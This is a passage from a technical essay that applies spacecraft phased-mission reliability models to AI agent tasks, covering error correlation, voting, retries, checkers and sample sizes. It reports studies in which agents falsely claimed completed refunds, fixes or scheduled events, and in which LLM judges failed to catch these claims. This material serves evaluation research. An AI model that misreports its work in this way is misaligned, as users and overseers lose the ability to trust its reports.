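- With probability c, the system contains the fault. It loses the component, but a backup may take over.
- With probability s, the fault is uncontained and brings down the whole mission, even if every backup works.

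The three probabilities add up to 1. If a component has probability q of a fault in a given phase, its probability of an uncontained fault in that phase is s × q.

Let Pu be the probability that the mission has no uncontained fault, and Q the probability that it fails given that it has none. The mission can fail in two ways. Either an uncontained fault occurs, with probability 1 − Pu, or none occurs and the contained failures are enough to defeat the mission, with probability Pu × Q. The two can't both happen, so the total failure probability is

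U = 1 − Pu + Q × Pu

This split lets the analyst keep using the decision diagrams. To find Q, the analyst runs the ordinary phased-mission calculation with each component's probability of a contained failure divided by its probability of having no uncontained fault. Pu is the product of all the components' probabilities of getting through the mission without an uncontained fault.

Xing and Amari apply the formula to the data-gathering system with eight components and three phases. For total failure, in which no phase returns good data, Q is about 0.0000002. But Pu is 0.999734, so U is 0.00027. Uncontained faults therefore account for more than 99.9% of the risk.

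Uncontained failures of the two type C components in phase 1 account for more than half of the total. Each component has a 0.0025 chance of failing in that phase, and 3% of those failures are uncontained, so together they contribute 2 × 0.0025 × 0.03 = 0.00015. Extra backups would barely reduce this system's risk, but better containment of type C faults could halve it. Uncontained faults matter less for an excellent result, which requires all three phases to succeed. In that case Q is already 0.0139, and uncontained faults raise U only to 0.0141.

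Extra backups can make a system less reliable, because each added unit could cause an uncontained fault. Suppose that a system needs only one working unit, that each unit has a 0.1 chance of failing, and that 5% of failures are uncontained (invented figures). The system fails 10% of the time with one unit, 1.9% with two and 1.6% with three, but 2.0% with four.

In an agent's work, a tool call that times out and then succeeds is a transient fault. A mistake that a check exposes before it does harm is a contained fault, and one that passes every check is uncontained. An uncontained fault ends the spacecraft's mission at once, but an agent's unnoticed mistake may do its damage much later or never, so treating every missed mistake as fatal would overstate the risk.

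(Xing and Dugan later distinguished uncontained faults that ruin one phase from those that end the mission. An agent that spoils a draft in a test environment has caused the first kind of fault, and one that deletes the live customer records has caused the second.)

### How many of their own mistakes do agents catch?

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured this for ten agents that work through a command line. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times. Language models read the records to find when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the files from that moment and ran the official tests on them to see whether the agent's own check had given the right result.

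| | Average of ten agents | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solution is correct | 32% | 12% | 49% | 49% |
| Check exposes an error when the solution is wrong | 61% | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Agent repairs an error that its check exposed | 49% | 24% | 75% | 71% |
| Solution is correct when the check finds no error | 52% | 30% | 64% | 67% |
| Final solution is correct | 57% | 27% | 79% | 78% |

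The agents nearly always checked their work, but they often missed errors or failed to fix the ones they found. Multiplying the average detection and repair rates, 0.61 × 0.49, gives a 30% chance that an agent both notices and fixes a wrong solution. The figure is 37% for GPT-5.5 and 41% for Claude Opus 4.8. A check that finds no error is weak evidence that the solution is correct, raising the probability from 32% to only 52% on average.

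GPT-5.5 failed to detect half of its own wrong solutions, a larger share than the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B missed. This is probably because GPT-5.5 makes fewer obvious errors, so its remaining errors are harder to find. If so, a company would need to measure coverage again after upgrading the model, because a more capable model may detect a smaller share of its errors.

Checks also raise false alarms. Correct solutions passed the agents' checks 90% of the time, and most of the rest received an error report. On average, 7% of error reports were false, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures depend on how accurately the language models labelled the runs. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three labelling models got 77% to 87% of the labels right.

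### Separate checkers

A company might prefer that a second model check the first one's work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on customer-service agents from eight model families. In 36% of the agents' 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund.

Five language models then read a sample of runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored each judge by how often it gave a false claim of success a higher suspicion score than a true one. Guessing would score 50%. No judge scored above 65% under any of five prompts, even with a description of the correct outcome. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple statistical classifier, trained on word patterns in labelled runs, reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen.

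The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better. But the judges could only read a record, whereas the agents that Luo and colleagues studied could run programs and inspect files. Access to the facts seems to matter, because false claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the result. Advani notes that other differences between the tasks could explain some of this gap.

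Unchecked claims are more dangerous when other agents rely on them, because an agent that believes a safeguard is in place may skip its own precautions. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) mechanically checked ten claims in which agents in a live system said they had fixed a problem, and 40% of the claims about code failed the check. Ten claims are too few for a reliable rate, but the check took little effort and didn't depend on another model's opinion.

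Checkers can also produce so many alarms that the alarms stop being useful. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an early version of an auditing agent 220 times and inserted errors into some of the documents. Their monitors produced more than 10,000 minor findings, but these didn't distinguish the runs with inserted errors from those without, because faults in the connections between the agent's stages affected every run. The company would have to repair those connections before it could measure coverage for ordinary mistakes.

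Even a small false-alarm rate adds up over a long task. If a checker wrongly stops a correct step 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, a perfect 20-step run has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *E-valuator* (2025) therefore controls the false-alarm rate for the whole run, which it defines as the probability of flagging a successful run as unsuccessful.

### Causes that several components share

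To include common-cause failures, the analyst lists the shared causes and the components each one would disable. For every combination of causes, the analyst marks the affected components as failed from the phase in which the cause occurs onwards, then calculates mission reliability in the usual way. The analyst then multiplies each result by the probability of its combination and adds up the products.

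Xing and Amari demonstrate this with a Mars orbiter. There is a 0.01 probability that a micrometeoroid destroys the whole spacecraft, and a 0.02 probability that a solar flare knocks out the computers that handle commands and data.

| Shared causes that occur | Probability | Chance of mission failure in this case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9702 | 0.1466 | 0.1422 |
| Micrometeoroid only | 0.0098 | 1 | 0.0098 |
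| Solar flare only | 0.0198 | 1 | 0.0198 |
| Both | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.0002 |

The total is 0.172, compared with 0.147 when the analyst ignores shared causes.

Shared causes can also depend on each other. In a version of the data-gathering example, a hurricane may strike in phase 1, lightning in phase 2 and a flood in phase 3. The probability of a flood is 0.6 after a hurricane and 0.03 otherwise. The backups can make up for the flood, which disables one type C and one type D component, but not for the lightning, which disables both type A components when the mission needs one of them. A hurricane or lightning strike rules out an excellent result, and we calculate that at least one of them occurs in 4.9% of missions. Without shared causes, only 1.4% of missions fall short of excellent.

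The number of combinations doubles with each new cause, and the analyst has to know the causes. When engineers can't list them, they often use a beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures whose cause affects the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) estimates a beta factor for AI reviewers from an earlier finding that nine language-model judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. If each judge misses 10% of errors, the beta factor is about 46%. In the safety standard IEC 61508, the expected range for diverse electronic controls is 0.5% to 5%.

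If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of errors, the chance that both miss the same error is 1% when they are independent, 1.4% with a beta factor of 5%, and 4.9% with a beta factor of 46%. At 46%, adding the second reviewer cuts missed errors by about half, not by the factor of ten expected under independence.

### What do a planner, an executor and a checker share?

In many agents, one model writes the plan, carries it out and checks the result, with the same context and instructions throughout.

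Suppose that the database migration agent misunderstands which records count as customers in 5% of runs (all the figures in this example are invented). The plan is then wrong, and the check passes it because it uses the same definition. In the other runs, the agent writes a wrong plan 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. The check catches 80% of these plans, and the agent repairs them. The chance that a wrong plan survives is

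0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.069

A tester who measures the check by planting unrelated mistakes would find that it catches 80% of them. If the tester applied that rate to all wrong plans, which make up 14.5% of the total, they would predict that 2.9% of runs keep a wrong plan. The true figure is 6.9%, and a second check with the same definition would lower it only to 5.4%, even if the two checks were otherwise independent.

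Using a different model for the check should help, but probably less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Pairs from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

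When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to check other models' answers, the checking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share mistakes. If two ideal forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical although neither made a mistake. The human figures also come from other research, so the questions may not be comparable.

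A test with programs gives clearer evidence because each output is either right or wrong. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. The new experiment used 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed an initial test and then ran on a million random inputs.

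At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents had made the same mistake. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the programming language or the agent often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

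Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would be about 173. The groups that failed at all failed on an average of 416 inputs and never on more than 419. This suggests that nearly all of them failed because of one shared mistake, which voting can't remove.

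Different models can also fail together for reasons outside themselves. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that models from different companies are not independent if they all read the same corrupted search index or use the same faulty tool. In the migration, three different models would approve the same bad plan if the company's documents defined "customer" wrongly.

### Trying again

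If an agent succeeds 74% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.26² = 0.932

The chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is lower if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 0.95 and half 0.53. The average rate is still 0.74, but the chance of success within two attempts is 0.9975 for the easy tasks and 0.779 for the hard ones, which averages 0.888. It is lower because most tasks that need a second attempt are hard.

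*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Once each model's average error on a question was subtracted, its repeated answers were almost uncorrelated, so the attempts were nearly independent given the question. But different models' average errors on the same question correlated at 0.83, or at 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging more attempts therefore reduces the random part of the error but not the part common to all attempts at a question.

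These calculations give the chance that at least one attempt is good, but the agent also has to recognise which one. The last row of the next table uses the rates that Luo and colleagues measured for a check that catches 61% of wrong results and passes 90% of correct ones. If the check reports an error, the agent starts again from a clean state and submits its second attempt. The task success rates are invented.

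| | Every task has a rate of 0.74 | Half the tasks 0.95, half 0.53 | Four fifths of tasks 0.925, the rest impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Two attempts, agent always recognises success | 0.932 | 0.888 | 0.796 |
| Two attempts, imperfect check | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.768 |

In the last column, further attempts could never raise the success rate above 0.8. An agent might face such a limit if its credentials lack a permission that some tasks need.

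Choosing among finished attempts has a similar limit. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a selector that picks a correct attempt with probability r when at least one exists. However many attempts the agent makes, it fails at least 1 − r of the time. In the middle column of the table, choosing between two attempts is better than making one only if r is above 0.83.

A majority vote can miss many correct answers that individual models find. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The best single model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer, so the vote often selected it.

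Recognising success is especially hard in open-ended tasks. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the same request can have several acceptable results, so a checker can't just compare the output with one right answer. They add that an agent's actions can have hard-to-verify side effects on files, databases and outside services.

Those side effects can make a second attempt less likely to succeed. If the migration agent copies half the records and then fails, starting again may copy them twice. Suppose damage from the first attempt cuts the second's chance of success from 0.74 to 0.37. Even with perfect recognition of success, two attempts then give 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.37 = 0.836 instead of 0.932. A false alarm could be worse, because the agent would repeat a transfer that had already succeeded.

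An agent can undo a failed attempt's changes to a database by restoring a backup, but it can't unsend an email. A reliability model therefore needs a separate probability that the agent can undo a failed attempt. The measurements above don't include this probability, and the table uses a value of 1.

### Voting before acting

An agent can reduce the need to undo actions by comparing several proposals before acting. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* shows how well this can work under favourable conditions. Its system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. For each move, the system collected at least three answers, discarded any that were too long or badly formatted, and continued until one move won the vote. It completed the puzzle without an error.

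Voting works well on small steps, as a simple calculation shows. If each answer is independently wrong 1% of the time, and voting between two possible moves continues until one leads by three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a million steps. Without voting, the model would make about 10,000 errors over the same number of steps.

This result requires errors to be independent. If the model usually gave the same wrong answer on one step in 100,000, a million steps would contain about ten errors, and more votes would only make those errors more certain. A few steps in the experiment needed many more votes than the others, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of correlated errors.

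*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* gives a floor for the failure rate in such cases. If a shared cause sometimes makes every voter right or wrong together, majority voting can't reduce the failure rate below one voter's failure rate multiplied by the correlation between voters. For an illustrative accounting entry with a failure rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12, the floor is about 0.7%. At that rate, an agent making 100 such entries would get them all right only about half the time. Other kinds of dependence with the same correlation could leave a failure rate as high as 3.1% per entry, which would reduce that chance to about 4%.

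The voting software can also fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read the hazard codes for nine chemicals from official web pages, ten times each. Their formula for the system's failure probability is

voter failure + (1 − voter failure) × failure of the vote when the voter works

This has the same form as the coverage formula, with a voter failure in place of an uncontained fault. If the voter failed 5% of the time, adding models could not bring the system's failure rate below 5%. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that voting would then lose most of its advantage over the second-best model.

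In the test, the best model made no mistakes and the worst failed on 30 of 70 attempts at chemicals with several hazard codes. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models. It failed once, when a server error removed one model's answer. The software then required the remaining two models to agree, so the vote lost a code that one of them had omitted. Voting therefore protected the system from its weakest model but did not improve on its best one, although nine chemicals are too few to rule out a benefit.

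In the Towers of Hanoi test, every voter also had a correct strategy to follow, which few agents have. The migration agent could use voting to choose the next command in a sound plan, but if the plan left out one type of customer record, every voter would work from the same incomplete plan.

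## What does a phased-mission model of an agent task look like in numbers?

There is no published phased-mission model of an agent to draw on, so we use invented numbers for the database migration. In the model, each run is in one of three states. A run is sound if its plan, tools and credentials are good enough to complete the migration. It is flawed if something is wrong that the agent hasn't noticed, such as a plan that leaves out one type of customer record. It has failed if the agent has visibly given up, crashed or used up its budget, and a failed run stays failed.

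### From planning to execution

Planning leaves 90% of runs sound, 8% flawed and 2% failed. Tool acquisition can then change a run's state:

| State after planning | Chance of being sound after tool acquisition | Flawed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Flawed | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

A sound run becomes flawed if, for example, the agent chooses a tool that shortens long addresses. A flawed run becomes sound if the agent comes across the missing records while looking for tools and corrects its plan.

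As with the boundary matrices for spacecraft, we add up every way of arriving in each state:

- Sound: 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.848
- Flawed: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.70 = 0.101
- Failed: 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.051

More than half of the flawed runs (0.056 of the 0.101) have carried their flaw over from planning.

Execution succeeds 85% of the time from a sound start. From a flawed start it succeeds 20% of the time, because the agent sometimes notices the problem while moving the records. Mission success is therefore

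0.848 × 0.85 + 0.101 × 0.20 = 0.741

Flawed starts make up a tenth of all runs but account for 31% of the failures (0.081 of 0.259).

### Two shortcuts

An evaluator who can't see the flaws might test each stage separately and multiply the visible pass rates. Planning visibly fails 2% of the time. Tool acquisition, tested with a good plan, visibly fails 3% of the time, and execution from a sound start succeeds 85% of the time:

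0.98 × 0.97 × 0.85 = 0.808

Nearly all of the error comes from execution. The calculation uses an 85% chance of success for runs with a flawed plan, when their actual chance is 20%, which adds 0.101 × 0.65 = 0.066 to the error. The remaining 0.001 comes from tool acquisition, which fails slightly more often when the plan is flawed.

A stricter evaluator might multiply the chances of staying sound:

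0.90 × 0.92 × 0.85 = 0.704

This treats every flaw as fatal, so it leaves out the runs that repair a flawed plan during tool acquisition and then succeed (0.017) and those that succeed from a flawed start (0.020).

Multiplying three pass rates gives the correct result only if the third is 0.781, the success rate of all runs that reach execution, in whatever condition they reach it.

### Choosing an improvement

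Suppose the company can pay for one improvement. A check before execution would find and repair 60% of the unnoticed flaws, which moves 0.0606 of all runs from flawed to sound:

0.9086 × 0.85 + 0.0404 × 0.20 = 0.780

A better transfer program would instead raise the success rate from sound starts to 0.90:

0.848 × 0.90 + 0.101 × 0.20 = 0.783

The results are so close that the company could choose the cheaper option. Using both would give 0.826. The product of visible pass rates has no flawed state, so it would have made the check seem worthless and the better program seem to add nearly five percentage points.

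The 60% is optimistic for an agent that checks its own work. The agents that Luo and colleagues tested found and fixed about 30% of their wrong solutions. At that rate, success would rise to only 0.761. A checker that shares the agent's misunderstandings could do worse.

False alarms could remove the benefit altogether. Suppose the check also objects to 10% of the sound runs:

| What happens after a false alarm | Mission success |
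|---|---|
| The agent looks again and changes nothing | 0.780 |
| A needless repair makes half of these runs flawed | 0.753 |
| The run ends | 0.708 |

In the last case, the company would be better off without the check. If every false alarm ends a run, the check helps only when it flags fewer than 5.5% of sound runs.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in success from any such intervention as

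p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the share of runs that fail without it, r is the share of those that it rescues, and d is the share of successful runs that it spoils. They trained a critic that ranked failing examples above successful ones about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness undid the agent's last action and let it try again. On a set of research questions, this left GLM-4.7's success rate at 70% but reduced MiniMax-M2.1's from 64% to 38%. A good critic can therefore do serious harm if the agent reacts badly to interruptions.

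The separate values of r and d need care because they include luck. If an agent had a 74% chance of success on every task, a check that did nothing would still appear to rescue 74% of failed runs and spoil 26% of successful ones. The two effects would cancel, so the net change would correctly be zero, but neither rate would measure the check's effect. *RESCUE* (2026), which studies alarms about robots, reduces this problem by restoring the same saved state and trying each response from it 4 times at first, and 16 times when the decision is close. It then uses a deliberately low estimate of success, which is sensible for deciding whether to act on an alarm but would bias a mission model.

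### Labelling sound and flawed runs

The company can estimate the planning and tool-acquisition probabilities by pausing each run at the end of a phase and having an examiner label its state. The examiner needs information the agent lacks, such as a complete list of record types. The agent must not see the label, because it might then fix a flaw it would otherwise have missed.

The agent's own report can't replace the examiner. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models a task with a simple service, such as a calendar, then silently changed the service and gave them a similar task. In one run, the agent listed an event's participants under "attendees", although the field was now named "guests". The service accepted the request and stored the event without participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event. When the documentation was complete,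 the agent reported success in 347 of 348 such failed runs.

A language model may also be poor at finding defects. The one used as a judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) found only about a fifth of the defects in agents that handle transactions. If such a judge reports no defects, correcting its count cannot recover the true number.

If the examiner does report some flaws, the company can correct their share with a formula that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

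true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of flawed runs that the examiner flags, and specificity is the share of sound runs that it passes. The company can estimate both from a sample that people have labelled carefully.

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.80 and the specificity 0.95. Of the runs that reach execution, 10.6% are flawed, but the examiner flags 13.0%. The formula recovers the correct share:

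(0.1298 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.106

But this doesn't correct the success rates measured from each state. A third of the flagged runs are sound, so flagged runs succeed 42% of the time instead of 20%. The model still predicts mission success of 0.741, but the calculated benefit of the check drops from 3.9 percentage points to 3.0. The model can therefore predict overall success accurately despite labelling errors that matter for the decision.

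The examiner's false alarms matter more when flaws are rarer, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for online content. If only 1% of runs were flawed, 86% of the runs this examiner flagged would be sound.

### Restarting from the agent's own work

To measure execution, the company should start it from the states the agent's own runs reached at the end of tool acquisition. Starting from a clean state can be misleading. In *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on customer-support conversations. When the models received the correct history before each turn, training raised their average success per turn from 28.5% to 47.7%. When they had to continue from their own earlier turns, the best model finished only 8 of the 77 workflows that needed tools. A language model that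 judged the whole conversations found no successes.

Errors that carry over may explain only part of this gap. Even with the correct history, the best model made exactly the right tool call just 18% of the time, and the workflows needed about two calls each. If no errors carried over, we would expect it to finish about 3% of the workflows, or about 18% if the two retries the test allowed were independent attempts. The measured 10% lies between these figures. The per-turn average was misleading partly because most turns required only text.

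*TRACER* (2026) makes a more direct comparison for tool selection. It tests agents once with the correct call inserted after each step and once with their own calls carried forward. Running the migration both ways would show how much the agent's earlier mistakes affect its later work.

Restarting a run requires saving more than its conversation. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) also saves the agent's memory, the simulated user and the environment, including any side effects of earlier tool calls. *SPROUT* (2026) requires the saved files and the agent's context to come from the same moment, and gives each restart its own copy of the files so that restarts can't affect one another. According to *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), passing consistency tests doesn't prove that a restored run will behave like the original, especially if it uses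 outside services. The company should therefore use test copies of both databases.

Engineers use restarts to study other rare events. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a method that saves the state of a simulated network whenever it moves a level closer to failure, then restarts the simulation from those saved states. The method estimates the probability of failure by multiplying the shares of runs that reach each successive level. This estimate is unbiased under ideal conditions.

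Writing flawed histories by hand would be quicker but could give wrong results. Xu and colleagues found that a single checking step in a hand-written history removed most of the harm from outdated experience, because the agents copied the check.

### How many flawed starts are enough?

The success rate from flawed starts is the hardest number to estimate, because only 10.1% of runs reach execution in that state. For a success rate p and a 95% margin of error m, the number of independent flawed starts needed is

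n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

With p = 0.20 and m = 0.05, n is 246. The company needs about 2,440 runs of planning and tool acquisition (246 / 0.101) to produce that many flawed starts. A margin of 0.10 requires 62 flawed starts, or about 610 runs.

The wider margin is enough to predict mission success, since an error of 0.10 in this rate changes the prediction by only 0.01. Choosing between the check and the better transfer program requires the narrower margin, because the check is the better choice if the true rate is below 0.15. But 2,440 runs may cost more than choosing the slightly worse option.

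The company can reduce the number of runs by executing each flawed start several times, although repeats from one start tend to have similar results. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between starts, not from luck between repeats. The repeats are worth about

(starts × repeats) / (1 + (repeats − 1) × ρ)

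independent executions. For a margin of 0.05, the requirements are:

| Executions per flawed start | Runs of the first two stages, ρ = 0.3 | Executions, ρ = 0.3 | Runs of the first two stages, ρ = 0.7 | Executions, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,440 | 246 | 2,440 | 246 |
| 4 | 1,160 | 468 | 1,890 | 764 |
| 16 | 840 | 1,360 | 1,750 | 2,832 |

At ρ = 0.3, four executions per start would require about half as many runs of the first two stages but nearly twice as many executions. This would be a good choice if execution costs the company little compared with planning, tool acquisition and labelling. At ρ = 0.7, repeated executions would save far fewer runs of the first two stages. The table also assumes that each flawed start comes from a different migration task.

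Both values of ρ are realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 between repeated runs of the same task on GAIA. They also ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of 50 research questions and measured a correlation of 0.735. We calculate that those 3,200 runs give about as much information about GPT-4o's average success rate as 68 runs on different questions. For a fixed number of runs, they therefore recommend more tasks with fewer repeats.

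### Testing the predictions

The company should keep some complete runs out of the estimates and use them to test the model, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does with simulated runs. All runs of the same task should go on the same side of the split, as Vasudev and colleagues arranged for their critic, so that the model is tested on new tasks. With 200 complete runs, each on a different task, the margin of error around 0.741 is about 0.06, which is small enough to rule out the first shortcut's 0.808 but not the second's 0.704.

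A correct prediction of overall success is weak evidence for this model, though. If all its rates come from the same complete runs, it will reproduce the success rate of those runs exactly, even if the three states leave out something important. The test is more useful when the rates come from restarted runs, because a wrong prediction can then show that restored states behave differently from the originals.

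Predictions about changes are more likely to be wrong. The model assumes that a repaired run is as likely to succeed as one that was never flawed, but flawed runs may come mostly from hard migrations. If repaired runs succeed only 60% of the time, the check raises mission success to 0.765 instead of 0.780.

To test this, the company can repeat each migration several times and compare the sound and flawed runs of each. These runs should start at different times, because Zhao warns that runs launched together may share the same server fault. The company can also use the check to repair some saved runs and then execute them. A few dozen repaired runs would show whether their success rate is closer to 85% or 60%.

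### Returning to planning

So far, a run never goes back. Suppose now that 30% of the flawed runs that reach execution return to planning when the agent discovers the problem. Another 20% succeed, as before, and the other 50% fail. The share of all runs that return is 0.101 × 0.30 = 0.0303. If x is the chance that a run starting at planning eventually succeeds, then

x = 0.741 + 0.0303 × x

which gives x = 0.764. Each run goes through planning 1 / (1 − 0.0303) = 1.03 times on average. For a chain with more states, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the matrix (I − Q)⁻¹, whose entries give the average number of visits to each state before the run ends.

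This equation treats the second round of planning like the first. In a real migration, the agent may return to planning with half of the records moved and less of its budget left. The analyst can represent this by making replanning a separate phase with its own probabilities. If replanning leaves 70% of runs sound, 25% flawed and 5% failed, and the later phases stay the same, a run that returns has a 69% chance of success. Mission success is then 0.762, which is close to the equation's result only because so few runs return.

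### When the model or its tools change

The estimates apply to one version of the language model with one harness and one set of tools. After an upgrade, even the correlation used in the sample-size calculation may be wrong. On the hardest level of GAIA, Mustahsan and colleagues measured a success rate of 6.6% and a correlation of 0.30 for GPT-4o, compared with 44.2% and 0.63 for GPT-5. On the research questions, GPT-5 again succeeded more often, but its correlation was 0.50, lower than GPT-4o's 0.74.

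A silent change in a tool can invalidate the estimates even if the model stays the same. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, agents given incomplete documentation succeeded on every task if they had experience with the current version of the service, on 63% if they had no experience, and on 23% if their experience predated the change.

Retesting only the stage that seems to have improved is risky. Suppose a new model executes sound plans successfully 90% of the time. The company keeps all its other estimates and predicts a success rate of 0.783. But the new model also checks its tools less carefully, so 10% of its sound runs, rather than 5%, become flawed during tool acquisition. The state before execution is then 0.803 sound, 0.146 flawed and 0.051 failed, and the true success rate is 0.752.

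The company would need about 720 complete runs before the difference between 0.783 and 0.752 exceeded the 95% margin of error. The rise in the flawed share from 0.101 to 0.146 would exceed its margin after about 240 accurately labelled runs, which would not need to go through execution.
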